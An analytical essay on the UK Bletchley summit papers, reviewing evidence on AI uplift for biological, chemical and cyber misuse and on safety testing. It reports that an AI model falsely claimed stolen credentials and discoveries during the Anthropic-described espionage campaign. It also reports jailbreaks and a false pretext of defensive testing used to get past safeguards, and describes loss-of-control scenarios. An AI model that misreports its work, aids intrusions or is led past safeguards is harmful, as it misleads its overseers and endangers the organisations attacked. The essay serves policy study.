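Annex B, the UK government's assessment of security risks, states twice that it excludes military uses of AI. It explains that it had to limit the analysis to key risks up to 2025 because generative AI is such a broad subject, but it gives no separate reason for excluding military uses. It discusses threats from criminals, terrorists, political activists and lone actors, but not from hostile states.

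The exclusion removes some serious questions. An army might use AI to choose targets or advise commanders, and a mistake could kill civilians even if nobody meant to misuse anything. The UK government acknowledged such problems in a later submission to the United Nations, citing "profound concerns about fairness, bias, reliability" and human responsibility, "especially in a military context". It also referred to its defence AI strategy and ethical principles, so the armed forces did have a separate policy, which the summit introduction does not mention.

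Military and civilian AI are also difficult to separate when the subject is misuse. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that people can misuse civilian AI to carry out cyber attacks and develop weapons systems. Annex B would cover a terrorist group that used a commercial chatbot to help design a weapon, but not an army's weapons laboratory that used the same chatbot for the same purpose. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, asked at the Lords hearing why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the Taskforce's security work.

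Diplomacy may explain some of this. CSIS notes that much of the debate in Washington on AI and cybersecurity was about China, including industrial espionage and the theft of AI companies' intellectual property. At Bletchley, the discussion of cybersecurity seems to have kept to non-state actors. Frank argues that it would have been incongruous to invite China and then let the meeting turn into an argument between rivals. The UK did not give this as a reason, but criminals and terrorists were an easier subject for the United States and China to discuss together.

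The Declaration does not specify who might commit misuse, so its wording also covers a government that uses a frontier model to attack another country's power grid.

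## What evidence did the UK papers give for biological and chemical misuse?

The UK government gave most of its evidence on biology and chemistry in one short section of the discussion paper, headed "Dual Use Science risks". The government warned there that people could use AI's scientific abilities to develop biological or chemical weapons, but acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of that risk.

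Six of the section's 16 footnotes cite a report by NTI, an American non-profit, that was still "forthcoming". The government relied on it to show that experts disagreed, that models could help design and troubleshoot experiments, and that barriers remained in the laboratory. Readers could not check any of these points when the discussion paper came out.

### Current capabilities

The government wrote that models could give users tailored scientific knowledge and instructions for laboratory work. It also referred to "studies" showing that models may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials, but the footnote lists only one, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes an exercise in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three small groups of students and instructors who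 were not scientists each spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might plan a pandemic and obtain what was needed. The chatbots answered most questions freely, and two groups used known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them. The exercise does not support such a strong claim. Every group had chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed. Nobody tried any laboratory work. The researchers called it "a qualitative classroom exercise" and accepted that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. The exercise was also about viruses, so it is weak support for the government's statement about chemical materials.

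The chemistry evidence came from systems that connect a language model to other tools. The government cited one of them, ChemCrow, three times. For the claim that models can direct laboratory robots and "cloud labs" (automated laboratories that people operate remotely), it cited *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* by Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023). They built an agent with separate modules that planned the work, searched the web, read technical documentation and ran code, and they delayed releasing their data, code and prompts because of safety concerns. A demonstration like this can show that a model can operate equipment, but not that an untrained person could use it to make a weapon. Elsewhere in its discussion paper, the government noted that the AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps.

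People can also use frontier models together with biological design tools. According to the government, these narrower tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions. Developers often publish the tools openly, which makes safeguards difficult. A chatbot might also help people use tools they could not otherwise operate.

The government cited Sandbrink (2023), *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, on design tools. The paper is an analysis of possible risks rather than an experiment. Sandbrink argued that a chatbot has some advantages over a search engine as a teacher because it can combine many sources, adapt to a beginner and mention things the user did not know to ask about. But he called it an "open question" whether the models of the day taught dual-use subjects better than search engines.

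One of his examples, recounted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with the nerve gas sarin in Tokyo in 1995. The cult's attempts at biological weapons failed, possibly because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working on. A chatbot might have corrected him, though the cult carried out its chemical attack without one.

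### Projected capabilities and impacts

The government expected future models to know more, reason better and make more complex plans. Some people thought that models would also generate images and video to make experimental instructions easier to follow, and that laboratories would become more automated.

The government's most important caveat in the section is that it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". The caveat appears under the heading of projected capabilities, but it applies equally to the evidence on current capabilities, including the MIT exercise.

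The government judged that the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", but that near-future models could increase it. It saw a particular risk where supply chains for biological and chemical materials already had weaknesses. For example, good instructions are more dangerous if a supplier sells sensitive materials without checking who the customer is. Significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained, but the government thought advances in AI and laboratory automation could reduce some of them. Its case in October 2023 was therefore mainly a forecast, based on demonstrations of what models could do rather than measurements of how much they helped anyone.

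### Annex B on weapons

Annex B, the companion assessment of threats up to 2025, is briefer on weapons. The UK government wrote that non-state actors could use generative AI to assemble knowledge for physical attacks, including with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Leading companies were building safeguards of varying effectiveness. The government expected other barriers to persist, such as the need for components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing), but said these barriers had been falling and AI could accelerate the trend.

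In a passage on terrorism, the government judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Annex B includes a scale that converts such phrases into probabilities.

| Judgement in Annex B | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI will enable less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
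| Physical supply chains will remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, including biotechnology, by 2025 | "realistic possibility" | 40–50% |
| The added risk from those technologies will come after 2025 | "likely" | 55–75% |

The government was almost certain that AI would open up new attacks and that supply chains would hold back sophisticated physical ones. These judgements are compatible because Annex B also covers digital attacks such as fraud and hacking. The government was 95–100% confident that supply chains would still be an obstacle, which is different from the chance that any particular plot would fail. Its forecast ran only to 2025 and gave no probability for a biological or chemical attack.

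### Why a test of uplift needs a control group

Suppose that 20 people with no plumbing experience try to fix a dripping tap with help from a chatbot, and 12 succeed. Another 20 beginners try the same repair with only a search engine, and 11 succeed. The chatbot group fixed only one more tap, which could easily be luck, although its result alone would have made the chatbot seem very useful.

The people with the search engine are the control group. Without them, an observer might credit the chatbot with all 12 repairs. The organisers should also assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the handier people might all choose the chatbot. The MIT exercise had no group with only a search engine, so it could not measure how much chatbots helped beyond what people could do with the web alone.

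### RAND's red-team study

Three months after the discussion paper, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published the results of a test that did include this comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams played attackers. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that 15 teams of three each had to plan one of four kinds of biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had one of two unnamed chatbots.

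RAND reported that the existing generation of language models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* quotes the finding that every plan was somewhere between "untenable and problematic", and the researchers' warning that the results were sensitive to who was in each team. With so few teams, one unusually able person could have affected the comparison.

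On publication, RAND's researchers concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the result, because the study had tested only the ability to write a plan. The result is now mostly of historical interest, since it concerns models available by the start of 2024, but the study did show that researchers could run the comparison that the UK government had found missing.

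### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 participants, chosen at random, used language models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are less likely to explain the outcome.

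The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped people who did not finish. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

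The trial was too small to be conclusive because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against very large uplift from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

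The trial also did not test whether a chatbot would help someone get past the supply-chain problem, which the UK government emphasised in Annex B. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This may be because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe in words. So the control group had quite good teaching material, as a real attacker with an internet connection would.

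### Larger effects on paper

Models of the same generation made a much greater difference in work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers also had results from experts without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

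The models often did even better on their own than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. However, the study had only 57 participants, and a few found some of the test questions online.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has also compared frontier models with web search. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probability: if one person in five succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that slightly more than half succeeded with a model.

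AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures for a control group. The link with heavier use is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because more determined people may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no such link in their cell-growing task.

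All of these comparisons with a control group were in biology. AISI also tests models on chemistry questions and found that they had passed its expert baseline there too. But a model's score on these questions does not measure how much it helps a person, and there is still much less evidence that AI would help someone make a chemical weapon.

### Developers' own assessments

Developers test their models for biological risk before release, often with fewer people than the academic studies. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found "notable uplift" in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. This result was one reason Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

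Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a small trial. Reflection, an AI developer, asked novices to spend five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some using a pre-release version of its Beam model and others using Kimi K3, a competing model. Assessors scored each plan against 14 elements required for it to work, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

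Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. However, participants could use only the model they were given, and the company described no group with only the internet. The design suits measuring marginal risk, meaning what Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers, but it cannot measure what either model adds to web search. Reflection also based its conclusion on the small sample and an outlier, but these are better reasons for uncertainty than for a finding of no uplift, unless the plans were all plainly unworkable.

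The Irish Times reported that by September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were increasing their work on biological testing and access controls. All three had programmes to vet users who wanted more advanced capabilities.

There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis reports that Anthropic had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons. Some requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, a kind of actor that Annex B had left out. The *Irish Times* described University of Cambridge research on the militant group Boko Haram, whose members had used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices. These cases do not show how much AI helped the people involved, or whether they could have found the same information elsewhere.

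### Old results and new models

Hong and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 gave novices little benefit, but they warned against using this result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A null result applies only to the models, people and tasks tested. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may get better at asking for help. An experienced biologist might also gain more from a model than a beginner who cannot recognise a wrong answer.

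There is some direct evidence that the mistakes mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of participants' conversations from Hong's trial. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 were more accurate. The 2025 trial is therefore a poorer guide to what current models can do, though novices might still fail, because a person can follow correct instructions badly.

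Some biosecurity researchers also think people have relied too much on the laboratory barrier. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They drew on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists rather than a controlled trial. The very low completion rate in both of Hong's groups is evidence against this view, at least for beginners with eight weeks to learn.

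The difference between results on a computer and results in a laboratory is probably the most useful finding so far. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. According to Enikos, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thought that current chatbots had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk, but that models built specifically for biology could change this.

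A new laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to find out whether the 2025 result still holds. Reflection has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models. The UK government has committed £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

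## What evidence did the UK papers give for cyber misuse?

The UK government was more confident about AI's effect on cyber attacks than on biological weapons. In its discussion paper, it judged that frontier AI was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks", but called the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security "still limited". The cyber section also had more footnotes (28 against 16), some of them about crimes in which people had already used AI.

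### The discussion paper's argument

The government said that a model could help unskilled attackers by advising them on methods, criticising their plans or finding information about a target. Some models had safeguards against this, but users often got past them with jailbreaks. The government described the help as limited, because current models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers, but expected it to grow as models improved.

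AI saved skilled attackers time. The government cited security researchers who had used AI to produce hard-to-detect malicious software much faster than experts previously could. It also cited users of underground hacking forums who claimed that tools like ChatGPT helped them recreate such software quickly. These claims are fairly weak evidence, since people on criminal forums may exaggerate.

The papers' strongest evidence was on social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving an attacker access or money. Criminals were already using AI to imitate voices and write persuasive personal messages. An accounts clerk, for example, might get a phone call in what sounds like her manager's voice, asking for a password. The government thought this mattered because most attackers get into an organisation's network by deceiving someone who works there.

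The government also thought future systems might carry out attacks on their own. It was particularly worried about systems that could copy themselves or keep improving their attacks, but reported only that "some work has started" on testing for this. The same ability appears in the paper's section on loss of control, where a system might gain money or computing power by breaking into other computers, so cyber risk falls under both of the summit's categories.

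Some of the sources provide little evidence about frontier AI. The government cited a 2018 conference presentation, given four years before ChatGPT's release, for its claim that AI creates new kinds of attack. Its examples of harm to essential services include attacks on Ukraine's power grid and on a software supplier to the National Health Service. These attacks show how much damage hackers can do, but not that AI helped them. The government never compared attackers who use AI with attackers who use ordinary hacking tools. It had admitted a similar gap in the evidence on biology, but did not mention this one.

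### Would attack or defence gain more?

The government left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. AI could help defenders notice unusual activity on a network, scan for weaknesses and catch employees who abuse their access, and defenders were spending heavily on it. But the government thought defence might fall behind in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws might require much more capable models than those of 2023. Attacks could also become too fast for human defenders.

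Companies could create new weaknesses by adding AI to their products. For example, an attacker might corrupt a model's training data. The government expected such weaknesses to need their own defences, so wider use of AI could make an organisation easier to attack as well as better protected.

### Annex B as a set of forecasts

Annex B is easier to check because the UK government attached probabilities to many of its judgements. The deadline for its predictions is less clear, because the government wrote "by 2025" and "to 2025" but also "over the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025. The end of 2025 is the latest reasonable deadline, so it gives the predicted events the most time to happen.

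Two of the government's forecasts were accurate. It thought open-source models were "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to overtake the leading commercial ones, and they did not, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the gap had narrowed to between four and eight months. The government also thought AI progress was "unlikely" (25–35%) to slow. Progress did not slow on AISI's cyber tests, where the length of task that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months.

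The most prominent judgement, that digital risks would be the most likely and have the highest impact, is harder to check. Testing it would require measuring how much of each harm AI had caused, then comparing harms as different as fraud losses and damage to public trust. The government gave no measure for doing so.

### Did AI fully automate hacking by the end of 2025?

The government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which on its scale means a probability of 25–35%. It did not define "fully automate", but it can't have meant only that a program attacks without human help, because computer worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s.

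"Fully automate" could reasonably mean that a person names a real target and an AI system then carries out the whole intrusion without anyone directing it. One success would be enough under a loose reading, but a stricter reading would require the system to succeed reliably against many kinds of target, since the phrase suggests that hackers are no longer needed.

The closest publicly reported case by the end of 2025 was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected that September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, a type of attacker that Annex B had left out. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". It got past the safeguards partly by pretending to run defensive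 tests for a legitimate security firm.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking into it and the choice of which data to take. In Anthropic's shorter account, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

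The percentage leaves out some of the human work. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He told CyberScoop, in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He thought that without AI, the operation would have taken a team of about ten people.

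Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This campaign therefore does not meet even the loose definition. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a practice network with nine stages and gives results for the first three. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two. A government could have secretly automated an attack, but on the public evidence no one had done so by the end of 2025.

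The forecast was reasonable, but one result can't show that 25–35% was the right probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Because the event did not happen, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.0025 for a forecast of 5%. To find out whether the government's "unlikely" means about 30%, someone would have to check whether about three in ten of many such forecasts came true.

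### What outside experts disputed

Most of the criticism was about how much Claude had contributed and how little of the evidence Anthropic had published. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the report had no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research laboratories.

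Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, made the more important objection that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. This is the question of marginal risk again. Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers relied mainly on existing open-source tools, so some of the work would have been automated even without Claude.

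Others doubted that Claude could have performed so well. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes security firm founder Dan Tentler, who refused to believe that attackers could get results from models "that nobody else can". Murray thought the model's false claims of success might explain why so few of the intrusions worked.

Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, but LeCun worked for a competitor, and neither side's motives show what Claude did. Anthropic corrected one exaggeration the day after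 publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude made thousands in total, often several per second.

If the critics are right, the campaign was less automated than Anthropic claimed, which would make it even clearer whether Annex B's forecast was correct. Their objections matter more for the general claim that AI has made attacks easier, because that claim depends on what the attackers could have done without Claude.

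### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts

In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect Britain from cyber attacks, published a more detailed assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It estimated separately how much AI would increase the capabilities of different attackers, including states, over the following two years.

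| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malicious software and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
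| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the NCSC's scale, "uplift" is larger than "moderate uplift". The NCSC judged that AI would help less-skilled attackers most with deceiving people, largely as the discussion paper had argued, but would not help them move through a network. It expected the more sophisticated uses to remain limited to attackers with expertise, money and good data. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

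In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would still have to take part. This is clearer than Annex B's forecast because it excludes simple and partly automated attacks, though the NCSC did not define "advanced". The campaign that Anthropic detected four months later fits the paper's description of skilled attackers automating parts of their work.

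The NCSC was also more specific about defence, expecting a divide between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and a large share that are more vulnerable. Attackers already needed only days to exploit some newly announced flaws, and AI would shorten this further. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security measures did not improve quickly enough. The balance between attack and defence could therefore differ greatly between a large bank and a small water company.

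### Simulated network attacks in 2026

AISI's 2026 results cast some doubt on the NCSC's forecast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, showed significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first studying a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated that it would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to The Decoder.

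Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had previously solved, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the difference between six successes and three could easily be chance.

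The test conditions matter more than the exact rates. AISI runs these attacks on simulated networks that it describes as "containing vulnerabilities", so there is a way in for a model to find. A real company might also have staff who notice an intruder and shut off access. AISI warned that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, and according to The Decoder, it was building harder tests with active defences. But the existing simulations do show that a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end, which no model could do in AISI's tests up to October 2025.

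AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this measure takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, that is the difference between tasks becoming 8 times as long and about 34 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI did not know whether this was the start of a faster trend.

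The two estimates may not be fully comparable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* used tasks that models complete half the time, while CyberScoop describes the later estimate as based on 80% reliability. This difference could explain some of the apparent acceleration.

Some people thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, they argued that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as predictions of damage. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because safeguards, better defences and a lack of willing attackers could also explain why there was no catastrophe.

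Safeguards on commercial models may only delay misuse, because open-weight models later reach similar capabilities and people can remove their safeguards. AISI found that one open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders may therefore have only about half a year to prepare for misuse of the capabilities that the best commercial models have now.

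Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. According to CyberScoop, an AI tool from the company XBOW reached the top of the leaderboards at firms that pay people to report security flaws. Neither example shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, so the discussion paper's question remains open.

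### Cyber and biological evidence compared

In 2023, the evidence for cyber misuse was stronger than the evidence for biological misuse because criminals were already using AI, mainly to deceive people. The biological evidence was largely demonstrations, a classroom exercise and expert opinion. But the best-documented cyber harms were familiar ones such as fraud and stolen passwords. The biological concern was about rarer events that could kill far more people, so weaker evidence might still have justified attention.

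The evidence on cyber misuse has improved more since then than the evidence on biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models' success rate on its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year's experience, rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% by October 2025. Tests on computers are also better evidence about hacking than about biology, since hackers do most of their work on computers. In biology, someone with a good written plan for an experiment still has to do the laboratory work, and beginners with models did not clearly do better at this than beginners without them in the 2025 trial.

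Biology has better evidence on uplift because researchers have compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Neither Anthropic's report nor AISI's network simulations include such a comparison. An equivalent cyber trial would randomly give some beginners a current model and others only standard tools, then ask both groups to break into a practice network with active defenders.

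## How did the summit texts tie safety testing to these harms?

The governments at Bletchley relied mainly on testing to deal with misuse. This approach starts by identifying a harm, such as a cyber attack, and the capabilities a model would need to help with it. Testers then check whether the model has those capabilities. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, limits who can use the model or withholds it. The Declaration describes this procedure only loosely, and the UK government supplied most of the detail in its own papers.

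### The Declaration's clause on testing

The Bletchley Declaration affirms that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, especially those that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". It lists safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as ways to meet this responsibility.

The Bletchley Declaration makes developers responsible for the safety of their systems, with testing as a means of ensuring it. If a company tested a model thoroughly, found that it could help people break into hospital networks, and released it unchanged, the company would not have met that responsibility. The declaration does not specify how much testing is enough, when developers should do it or who should check the results.

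In the next sentence, the countries encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". The Declaration comes closest here to describing the whole procedure, because it connects misuse to a capability, a measurement and a remedy. But "encourage" is weaker than "affirm", and the sentence is about openness, so a company could comply by publishing even a poor plan.

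The Declaration's paragraph on safety testing does not mention cybersecurity or biotechnology. Its only link to them is the word "misuse", which also appears in the paragraph on risks. Readers can reasonably infer that developers should test for cyber and biological misuse, but the Declaration includes no such instruction.

The governments' agenda includes evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise as parts of the domestic policies each country would build, but the governments did not commit to testing any model themselves.

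### Thresholds and tests in *Emerging processes*

Five days before the Declaration, *Emerging processes*, the UK government's catalogue of practices for developers, had described a much more specific procedure called responsible capability scaling. A company decides in advance how much risk it would accept from a model and commits to particular protections if the model reaches that level. If the protections are not ready by then, the company should be prepared to pause training or reduce access to the model.

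One of the government's examples was a company that wants to avoid releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyber attacks or fraud. "Significantly" is too vague to test, so the government wanted thresholds tied to specific observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. For instance, a company might give its model 20 practice programs with known security flaws and set the threshold at ten successful break-ins. The government also advised companies to leave a margin in case a model overshot the threshold, so the company could start adding protections at six.

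After putting the protections in place, the company would assess the remaining risk and decide whether it needed more protections. The government suggested that companies inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before release.

The government also listed dangerous capabilities that developers could test for, including writing code to exploit software flaws, deceiving or manipulating people, and helping users develop or obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The list is much more specific than anything in the Declaration.

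Developers would begin testing before they trained a model, by evaluating older or similar models to estimate how dangerous capabilities grow with size. They would test again at set points during training, most extensively before release, and at regular intervals afterwards. Early tests matter because someone could steal a dangerous model that the developer never meant to release. Updates and new tools can also make previous results obsolete, so testing would continue after release.

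The government wanted independent evaluators to take part, especially before release, and suggested giving them two kinds of access. Evaluators could use a version of the model without safety measures to find out what users might get from it if the safeguards failed. They could use all the parts of the finished product, including its filters, to find out whether the safeguards work.

The government acknowledged that many relevant properties of models had no accepted evaluation methods, and that nobody knew how reliable the existing methods were. It therefore advised companies to also consider other evidence, such as expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour.

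### The companies' own policies

The UK government had asked leading developers to describe their policies in the nine areas that the catalogue covers. Its page lists policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its press release of the same day lists only six companies, omitting Inflection without explanation. Neither list includes Mistral or xAI, although both companies joined the session on testing the following week.

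Summit participants discussed these policies at a roundtable chaired by Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary. According to the summary that the UK government published as chair, companies were making significant progress, but their policies needed to develop further within "months, not years". The policies were only a baseline and did not replace government standards and regulation. The summary also called for standardised benchmarks from trusted outsiders, such as the new British and American safety institutes.

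Common benchmarks are useful because companies that choose their own tests and thresholds can reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. A company under commercial pressure could also choose a test that its model is unlikely to fail, or a threshold that the model is unlikely to reach.

### Why the strength of safeguards became a policy question

In its discussion paper, the UK government described safety testing of frontier AI in 2023 as "ad-hoc", without established standards or a scientific basis. It also judged that safeguards against harmful requests were "not robust", since simple jailbreaks often got past them. Researchers had published thousands of papers on making AI systems more robust, but the problem remained unsolved.

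Testing is difficult partly because developers specify a learning process rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. That process produces hundreds of billions of numbers that even the developers cannot interpret. Testers therefore have to try inputs and see what the model does, and they can try only a small fraction of the possible ones. The government noted that users and researchers often discovered capabilities that tests before release had missed. People could also make a released model more capable quite cheaply, for example by connecting it to better tools.

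A test that finds a dangerous capability is strong evidence that the model has it, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Likewise, one successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a gap, but a hundred failed attempts don't rule one out.

Suppose a model can give useful help with a cyber attack. If its safeguards hold, a company can offer it to millions of people at fairly low risk. If determined users can easily get past the safeguards, the model is almost as dangerous in their hands as it would be with no safeguards. The company can then restrict who uses the model, delay its release until the safeguards improve, or accept the risk.

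That choice affects many people outside the company. Ordinary customers might lose a useful product, and an attack might harm people who have never used it. The government warned that developers may invest too little in safety because society bears much of the harm and because they are competing to release products quickly. It also wrote in *Emerging processes* that if jailbreaks persisted and models became dangerous enough, "significant restrictions on model use may be warranted".

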